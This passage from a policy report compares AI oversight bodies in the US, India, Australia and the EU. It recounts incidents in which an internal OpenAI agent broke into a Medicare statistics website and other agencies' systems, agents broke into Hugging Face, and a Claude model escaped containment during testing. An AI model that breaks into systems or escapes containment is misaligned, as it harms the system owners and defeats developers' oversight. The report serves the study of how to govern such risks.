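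An oversight body that needs each company's permission for each release can evaluate only what the company lets it see. Putting money and access, including access to unreleased internal models, into the same multi-year agreement would keep a company from quietly withdrawing one of them. Evaluators also need secure careers and conflict-of-interest rules, or the job becomes a way to get hired by the companies they evaluate.

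The last problem, measurement, affects every plan for testing AI. Models quickly reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, test reports omit the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate issued in March is weak evidence about a system that has changed by June. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying how a company tests and monitors its models, rather than a single score, and want the body to admit that its early findings are provisional. That admission would be honest, but it would weaken the body's authority in a dispute with a company that wanted to release a model.

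### Auditors and evaluators by agreement

While these plans wait, the administration has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. This arrangement may be good enough for a first year, but no law requires a company to keep an auditor it dislikes.

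Two of the six have gone further and let evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

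OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These evaluators may well learn more than any government tester does. Someone who spends months inside a company can see how it makes decisions and which warnings it ignores, which a two-week test of a finished model can't show. But the comparison with bank examiners overlooks the important fact that METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation. A bank can't remove its examiners, because the law put them there, and they answer to a regulator that can punish the bank. Redactions also matter, as Liam Byrne's committee found when it asked for the missing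 parts of METR's report on AI research at Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every frontier laboratory. Under the proposal, which outlines legislation but is not a bill, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

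David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by backing rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so that requirement would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. A company that helps to write the rules also has a chance to leave out those it dislikes.

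But the waiting period would most burden whichever company was ahead, which is often Anthropic, and a government that could block risky training could block Anthropic's. Sacks's criticism also goes beyond Amodei's motives. He has objected to government approval of AI models more generally, complaining in July that America was "tying itself in knots" while a Chinese developer caught up. Whether such a law served the public or Anthropic would depend on details that Amodei's outline leaves to Congress, especially who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and whether a company can dismiss them.

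## India's governance group, expert committee and safety institute

India has decided, for now, not to create an AI regulator. A group of ministers and senior officials steers policy, a committee of experts advises the group, a safety institute does technical work, and existing regulators enforce existing laws. This model costs little and takes no powers away from existing bodies, but it works only if the regulators already have the powers they need and the group can get them to act together.

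### Why India relied on existing laws

The design of these bodies comes from the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released in November 2025. A committee of officials and outside experts, led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote the guidelines after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 public submissions.

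The committee wanted India to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It found that existing laws already covered many of the harms. Impersonating someone with a deepfake, for example, can lead to charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The committee also feared that heavy rules would burden a young industry, so it preferred voluntary measures that regulators could later make compulsory. It advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. Amlan Mohanty, a lead author, defended the approach to DW as "balanced, agile and flexible", in contrast to the EU's detailed law.

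The committee thought existing laws had gaps. Indian law forbids using prenatal scans to reveal the sex of a foetus, because some parents would abort girls, but people could use an AI model that reads scans to get around the ban. The Information Technology Act is more than two decades old, and its main category for online businesses, the "intermediary", covers search engines and even cyber cafes. The committee was unsure how this category applied to a company whose model writes its own answers.

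Events in early 2026 gave the approach some support. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that new rules under the Act, in effect since February, require platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. In April the Delhi High Court restrained people from using AI to exploit the film star Allu Arjun's name, image and voice. But deepfakes are an easy case for existing law because the victim is identifiable and the wrong is familiar. A model that could help someone attack a power grid may break no law until someone uses it that way.

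### The group that India planned and the group it got

The committee recommended a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government. MeitY created the body on 13 April 2026 through its *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), which changed the name and other parts of the committee's proposal.

| | As recommended in 2025 | As created in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
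| Chair | The government's principal scientific adviser | The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, with the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, as vice-chair |
| Ministries and departments | Electronics and IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | Electronics and IT, science, telecoms, economic affairs |
| Other officials | NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) and the scientific adviser's office | The scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat |
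| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection and sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India | None |
| Aims | Coordinate policy, hold firms to existing law, study risks and gaps in the law | The same, plus planning AI's deployment and preparing for its effects on jobs |

The group's three new economic tasks are to draw up a roadmap for deploying AI over the next decade, assess the effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Vikaspedia, a government information portal, traces these tasks to the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's yearly review, which called for an authority that could fit AI deployment to labour conditions and social stability.

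The "defer" category could make the group more cautious than its title suggests. For instance, it might advise against automating call centres until the workers could find other jobs. But the group is to judge readiness by data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity for labour adjustment, not by whether the model itself is safe.

The group's legal basis is an office memorandum, an internal government order that Vaishnaw approved. Parliament did not vote on it, and a minister could restructure or dissolve the group with another memorandum. Under the order, the group must issue guidelines that hold firms to Indian law, but it has no power to fine companies or demand documents, and no duty to publish its advice or decisions.

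### Experts who answer to the ministry

On the same day, the ministry set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee. It is purely advisory and meant to turn technical questions into advice the group can use, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). It covers new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in the law, foreign policy developments and India's diplomacy.

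MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists six members. The ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant, is the chair. Ravindran and Rajat Moona, who directs IIT Gandhinagar, are academics. The other three represent industry associations, which Tech Observer identifies as the software industry's Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. Tech Observer called this a balance of academic expertise and industry perspective. The 2025 guidelines had also suggested specialists in law, public administration and national security, but the final list reserves no seats for them.

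The industry associations hold half the seats, which gives them a strong position on a committee that will advise on which rules their members should follow. They know what a rule would cost and whether engineers could comply with it, which officials need to know too. But consumer groups, trade unions and digital rights organisations have no seats. When the ministry proposed stricter labelling of AI-generated content, the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship" and the Editors Guild of India demanded that the ministry withdraw the plan, Nadkarni reports. Neither has a seat from which to make that argument before the government settles on a policy.

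Independence from the ministry is even weaker. S. Krishnan, the secretary who runs the ministry, chairs the expert committee, convenes the governance group that receives its advice, and works for the minister who chairs that group. Experts who thought the ministry was making a mistake would have to send their warning through him.

The ministry that oversees safety policy also has a financial interest in some AI developers. Its IndiaAI Mission, which promotes the industry, chose four start-ups to build Indian models and offered to cover up to a quarter of their computing costs, with 60% of that support as equity. The British institute faces a similar tension between testing AI companies and attracting them, but the British government's interest is less direct.

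The governance group's exclusion of regulators has drawn the most public discussion. Nadkarni lists the telecoms, competition, data protection, banking and securities regulators among those left out, and says their absence has raised questions about how comprehensive the system is. The regulators know how companies in their sectors use AI, and the group will depend on them to carry out its decisions. But there is also a case for leaving them out, because the Reserve Bank has its own founding law, and a regulator that sits on a group chaired by a minister may find it harder to disagree with that minister later.

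The government says in IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* that the group will bring faster coordination and clearer decisions while regulators keep their existing roles. Having a senior minister as chair probably does help with speed, because a cabinet minister has a better chance than a scientific adviser of making two departments stop contradicting each other.

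### What the safety institute can test

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which a division of MeitY runs. The 2025 guidelines describe a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central secretariat coordinates work by universities, companies, start-ups and public bodies. The division finds partners by inviting project proposals, and IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* reports calls from December 2024 and February 2025. This approach lets the institute start work without first hiring a large staff, but it is poorly suited to urgent tests of an unreleased model, which need a permanent team and tight secrecy.

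The projects under the Mission suit the spokes better. They include ways to detect bias, protect privacy, explain a model's outputs and remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, which researchers call machine unlearning. The institute is also supposed to draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of institutes, although India is not one of the network's ten members. Its known output is mainly research and tools, and it does not seem to have published anything comparable to the British or American reports on particular frontier models.

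Several close observers of Indian AI policy think the country still lacks a working body to test AI systems. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, praise the system's design but write that it still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Ravindran led the drafting of the guidelines and sits on the expert committee, so this criticism carries more weight than an outsider's would. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared on 1 October, nearly a year after the guidelines described the existing institute as "recently established".

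Access to models is a harder problem for the institute than computing power, since most frontier developers are American and the institute has no legal right to examine their work. Computing power is probably not holding it back. By August 2025 the Mission had more than 38,000 specialised chips available to researchers and companies at subsidised prices, far more than CAISI+, the proposed larger American centre, would need.

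India's efforts to obtain Anthropic's restricted Mythos model show how much such access depends on the US government. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Krishnan said India was negotiating with the US government to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Krishnan estimated that India could do 60–70% of the planned security testing with models it already had. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that by October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Mythos and was using it on limited datasets in an isolated environment. That is valuable, but CERT-In is using the model to look for flaws in software, and evaluating Mythos itself would require much of the special access that the British institute negotiates.

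The institute could do more with models already on the market. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that tests in India should account for its languages, regional accents, castes and religions. A foreign institute is unlikely to do this well, and much of the testing requires only an ordinary customer's account.

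### How the system would handle a faulty lending model

Suppose that five Indian banks use the same American model to screen loan applications, and that it wrongly rejects creditworthy people from certain castes.

Someone first has to notice the problem, and a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved. Under the guidelines, companies should provide a way to complain, and a proposed national database would let firms report AI incidents without fear of penalties. But the database is a medium-term goal and reporting would be voluntary, so the Reserve Bank might well hear of the problem only through complaints or its own inspections.

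The safety institute would then be the natural body to investigate. Its partners could send the model thousands of invented applications, identical except for surnames that suggest different castes, and compare its answers. The institute could give its findings to the Reserve Bank, the expert committee and the governance group. The committee could brief the governance group on whether other industries were using the same model.

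The Reserve Bank would decide what the banks had to do, because the guidelines leave enforcement in finance to it and the finance ministry. It has strong powers over banks. In 2024 it barred Kotak Mahindra Bank from signing up new customers online because of weaknesses in the bank's technology. It might respond more mildly to a first mistake, since a committee it set up has recommended tolerance for one-off AI errors. If the banks had misused personal data, the Data Protection Board could also act.

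The governance group would matter most if insurers, employers and hospitals had bought the same model. It could issue guidelines, recommend a change in the law or ask the buyers' regulators to respond together, but it could not order a buyer to stop using the model.

The American developer would be the hardest to regulate. The Reserve Bank could stop banks from using the model, but it does not supervise the company that made it. MeitY administers the Information Technology Act, which is unclear about AI developers' duties. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, acknowledges that it is not clear enough how liability is divided between developers, the companies that deploy their models and users. The developer might fix the fault to keep its customers, but nobody in the system clearly has the power to make it do so.

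The system would cope less well if criminals used a model to break into the banks. Ordering the banks to stop using the model would achieve nothing, because they would not be the ones using it. CERT-In could warn the banks and help them recover, but preventing the attack might have required testing the model, and perhaps restricting it, before release. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) calls frontier AI a systemic operational risk and argues for stronger evaluation.

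### Pressure for binding rules

Whether India needs a regulator therefore depends largely on which of these two dangers matters more. Padmanabhuni wants one "with actual teeth" for high-risk and frontier AI, able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, replies that India mostly uses other countries' models and that a blanket law would burden its start-ups. Mangalwedhe would make rules binding where companies use AI for hiring, credit, insurance or public services. Rules for the models themselves would stay voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale or a deployed system causes systemic harm.

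Mangalwedhe's plan suits the lending case, since the banks are in India and the Reserve Bank can punish them. It does little about the cyberattack, and a purely Indian regulator would also do little if the developer could stay out of the country. India's huge market gives it more bargaining power than Britain has, but a regulator would still need people who can run the tests. Mangalwedhe and Padmanabhuni agree that India must improve its testing.

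Officials have said more about the governance group's plans than about its decisions. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026), published two weeks after the group was created, reported that senior officials expected it to push for a single legal framework covering every AI company operating in India, including developers of language models. They also expected the group to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education that could show results within 12 to 18 months. Such a framework would go well beyond the 2025 guidelines, which stated that a separate AI law was not needed at that stage. In late September, Business Standard still described India's approach as relying largely on existing laws and regulators.

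The summer's incidents have since strengthened the case for at least one binding rule. Ravindran and Joshi call for mandatory incident reporting. They point out that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the laboratory responsible needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to get a full picture of what had happened. A reporting duty would be a modest addition to India's system, because CERT-In already receives reports of cyber incidents. It would also give the safety institute real cases to study.

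## Australia's institute and its planned regulator

At the end of 2025 Australia, much like India, expected existing laws to cover most harms from AI, and a safety institute without legal powers was to advise the regulators that enforced them. Eleven months later the government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies. In between, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, and OpenAI had taken nearly three months to tell anyone in Australia.

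### From advisers to an institute

The government's first plan, in 2024, was to set up an expert advisory body. *AI on a budget*, a report by Dudley-Nicholson for the AAP news agency, said the body was expected to develop mandatory guardrails, or binding safety rules, for AI. At a summit in Seoul that May, Australia also promised to create a safety institute.

On 25 November 2025 the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, announced the institute, which replaced the advisory body. The government also dropped the mandatory guardrails. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that the country had relied on voluntary guidance instead of a comprehensive AI law.

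Charlton argued at the press conference that any rules made that day would be out of date within six to twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). That is a fair point about detailed technical rules, but a duty to tell the government about a break-in would have been just as useful a year later.

The institute had broad support. The Business Council of Australia and the national academy of technological sciences and engineering had called for one, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. Australians for AI Safety (2025), a campaign group, called the announcement a "great start" but warned that the institute's success would depend on its leadership and focus.

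### A branch of the industry department

The institute's budget is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year. These figures come from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law. Over the first four years, the budget averages about A$7.5 million a year, or roughly US$5 million, a third of what the American centre had for 2026.

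The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division and has four teams. One watches for new risks and harms, one tests advanced models, and one advises agencies and regulators. The fourth manages the flow of information between the institute and the rest of government, and tracks what regulators do about each risk. According to the papers, the institute is "not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. The department expected the institute to be able to test frontier models in-house by the end of April 2026.

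Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI, heads Australia's institute. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) reports that Conroy plans to address harms already affecting Australians, especially the most vulnerable, as well as frontier risks. That is a broader scope than the British institute has had since 2025, and the Australian institute has a small fraction of its funding.

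Australia's AI Safety Institute works with the Gradient Institute, a research body, on the risks of AI agents interacting with one another, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment. It also takes part in the international network's joint tests, one of which covered data leaks, fraud and cyber threats from AI agents. The institute's *About us* page also mentions memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories. These agreements let it work with developers but give it no right to demand a model.

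Ayres (2025) promised in the official announcement that the institute would publish research and operate transparently. But according to the department's papers, the main channel for passing the institute's findings to industry and the public is another body, the National AI Centre, whose job is to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The centre may be good at explaining technical findings to businesses, but the institute would do better to report alarming results itself.

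### The argument over money and independence

At a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026, independent senator David Pocock asked Ayres why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment and why the institute had so little money. Britain's institute had about A$120 million a year, sixteen times the Australian institute's annual average, while Canada's had A$50 million over five years. Weatherall adds that Singapore's has about A$11 million a year.

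Ayres replied that the institute would grow stronger with time and that the British and Canadian institutes also sat inside government departments. The comparison is accurate, but the British institute's location does not explain its success, which owes a lot to money, skilled staff and direct access to the prime minister. Conroy's branch, by contrast, sits within a division of a department. Dudley-Nicholson reports that Ayres had "no apprehensions" about the department's ability to give him frank and fearless advice, but his answer did not address whether it would report as frankly to the public.

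Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed raising the institute's funding to as much as A$100 million a year. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, makes the case partly on economic grounds: testing and compliance firms tend to gather where oversight is credible, and a government without expertise may regulate too heavily out of caution. Chaney also pointed out that the British institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model while Australia had not, and attributed this to Britain's larger budget. More funding probably helps, but Britain still lost access for 17 days in September.

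Good Ancestors, a charity, surveyed 139 AI safety professionals. Greg Sadler, who runs the charity, also speaks for Australians for AI Safety. Many of the respondents know the work, so their answers are useful evidence of what a testing body needs. They are weaker evidence of how much Australia should spend, because people who choose this field already think the risks are serious, and some of them would be candidates for jobs at a larger institute. Good Ancestors had also campaigned for the institute.

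Weatherall reports that a much larger budget had strong support at a national forum on AI safety in July 2026. Charlton told the forum that powerful models "are already doing things their creators never intended". No one in the Australian government, including Charlton, knew that one of these models had done something unintended on a government server a few weeks earlier.

### How an agent got into a Medicare website

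In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

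The site lets anyone request reports on Medicare spending. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the request form, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

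OpenAI did not notice at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company searched billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. It then waited four weeks to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

The warning came at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the email the following afternoon. Staff began checking whether the flaw was real only after the weekend. They confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which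 draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

The AI Safety Institute, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator all learned of the breach nine days after the email. The institute had a team for passing information around government, but the institute was not part of the procedure for handling a security report. OpenAI had not told it either. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

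The story became public around 24 September. Information Age reports that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up an Australian taskforce (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). By 6 October the count of accessed federal and state websites was at least five.

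### What Parliament and the government's own review advised

A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, questioned Kwon on 6 October. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for more, so the Australian institute's average yearly budget would pay for about ten days of that search. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

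Six days later the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) lists its main proposals on security:

- The government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents.
- Security agencies should get early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train models in Australia.
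- The government should immediately review how it protects its stores of data.

If the committee's experts had been working inside OpenAI, they could have told Australia about the breach in August, when OpenAI first recorded it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since voluntarily let some evaluators in, but the committee's experts would report to government. The condition on training would apply only to companies that want to build models in Australia, so a company could avoid it by training elsewhere and still sell to Australians.

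The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It is also fairly critical of the government's performance. Procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks, but no one had designed them for an AI agent that broke in while doing research for its developer. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of event, so they did not consider early on what it meant for policy and regulation.

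The review's 18 recommendations include that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", meaning actions that a model's developers did not intend. The review also recommends that the government exchange staff with frontier companies and encourage them to do research, training and safety work in Australia, which would give it more leverage over them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes two possible changes to criminal law. The worst breaches of regulation would carry criminal penalties, and a new offence of failing to prevent harm would apply if a company's model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

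The second change responds to a gap in hacking laws that the incident exposed. These laws usually require intent to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to. Several Australian experts wanted the company charged. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

### The planned regulator

On 10 November Albanese said the government had accepted all 18 recommendations and would create an AI safety regulator. Accepting advice to "consider" something commits a government to very little, but the regulator is a firmer promise. The regulator would enforce legislated national AI standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development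 and use, identify and manage serious risks, and tell the government quickly about incidents.

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that broke these rules, refused independent checks of its models or was slow to report an incident. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks and stay in the industry department. This arrangement would separate testing from enforcement, as many people in Britain have proposed, and the institute's requests for models would gain some legal force.

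The breach only partly explains the change. By July, two months before anyone in government knew about the agent, Albanese had already promised a framework based on standards, according to Baker McKenzie. But that plan's significant requirements, including rules on energy and water, applied to the operators of large data centres. The breach seems to have made the safety of the models themselves a much higher priority.

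The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 but has not set the size of the penalties. The announced powers do not seem to include blocking a release, so a company might be able to pay a fine and go ahead with the release. It is also unclear how quickly a company would have to report, who would appoint the regulator's head and whether a minister could give that person orders. The testers would still work for the industry minister, so their checks would be independent of the companies but not of the government.

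Staffing may be the hardest problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" The department designed the institute to monitor risks and give advice, with a budget of about A$7.5 million a year. Regularly assessing every frontier model on sale in Australia would require far more money and many more specialists, and a company facing a penalty would look hard for mistakes in the tests.

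### Whether the plan goes too far

One objection is that the plan expands government power too far, and parts of it do invite abuse or error. "Misaligned behaviour" could cover anything from a serious break-in to a model that ignores a formatting request. A duty to report all of it would overload the regulator with trivial cases and give officials a detailed view of companies' research. The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm depends on what counts as "reasonable steps" for a frontier model, and there is little agreement on that yet. A cautious company might keep its products out of Australia rather than risk prosecution.

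The government has also been slow to allow scrutiny of its own conduct. Albanese at first withheld the full review, apparently on national security grounds. The emails showing who knew what became public on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

Still, the objection is much stronger against the criminal offence than against the duty to report. Reporting a break-in to the system's owner is a modest requirement, and two of the companies most affected say they would welcome it. Parliament could limit the duty to incidents that affect someone else's systems or pose a serious danger, and let courts review the regulator's penalties. Australia also has some experience regulating foreign technology companies. Its eSafety Commissioner, an office created in 2015, has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 since December 2025.

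### What more independence would have changed

A more independent institute would have done little to prevent the breach. The agent was running inside OpenAI during training and evaluation, so even a thorough test of models awaiting release could have missed it. To prevent the breach, OpenAI needed to restrict and monitor its own agents. A regulator can require this if its rules cover development as well as release, as the planned standards would.

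The delay had several causes that call for different remedies. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 and knew about it for at least 29. A three-day reporting deadline, for example, would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Only a duty to monitor agents as they run would have shortened the first period. Penalties matter for both duties because a company embarrassed by an incident has a reason to keep investigating quietly.

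The government was to blame for the nine days that followed. It needed someone to check the inbox at weekends, a named contact for AI companies and a rule that the institute be told about any incident involving an AI agent. None of this requires a new law or a more independent institute. The independent national audit office (ANAO) had already rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", yet in September the agency was still checking the inbox once a day.

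Independence would have made more difference afterwards. The government investigated its own response, and Marles described the unpublished report as proof of "really good cybersecurity protections". An institute with a legal right to publish could have given the public a separate account within days. Independence will matter even more once the regulator exists. The government wants frontier companies to bring research and training to Australia, and the regulator may one day have to decide whether to penalise a company that has just agreed to come. That decision would be much harder if a minister could dismiss the regulator's head at will.

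## The European AI Office and its independent scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office can test general-purpose AI models and also enforces the law against the companies that make them, two jobs that many people in Britain want to keep separate. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can demand access to a model, order its developer to withdraw it and fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and the Office seems to have used just the mildest of them so far.

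### What the Commission can do to a developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under *Article 88*, the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models and must entrust the work to the AI Office.

Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

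| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must state the purpose of the request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts | The documents are not enough to judge compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a developer comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a systemic risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
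| 101 | Fine a developer | The developer acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission can fine a company for ignoring one of these requests or for supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million.

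The European Commission issued procedural rules for evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), two weeks before its powers began. Under these rules, it can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights and source code. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the tests. The British institute has to negotiate for this kind of access.

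In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Otherwise a developer does not need approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem and decide to act.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also give the Office sole charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. The Office can inspect the companies behind these systems remotely or on site and recover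 its costs when it finds a breach.

### Four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, had found the Office very cooperative until it sent the requests.

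The Office soon faced a harder case after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to make this threat in connection with specific incidents.

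*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office wanted to know about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. In November it was also asking about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

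On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. But the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

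The Commission's case would be strongest for a model already on sale in Europe when it escaped, because the exemption would be hard to invoke. The Commission declined to tell reporters which versions were available in the EU. Timing is also a difficulty, because although the duties have applied since August 2025, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. The Commission may find it easier to penalise a company for what it has failed to fix since.

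The Office has not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine, which is not very surprising after four months. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening proceedings against it. But the Office extracted answers from companies that had not volunteered enough information, which no British or Australian body could have done.

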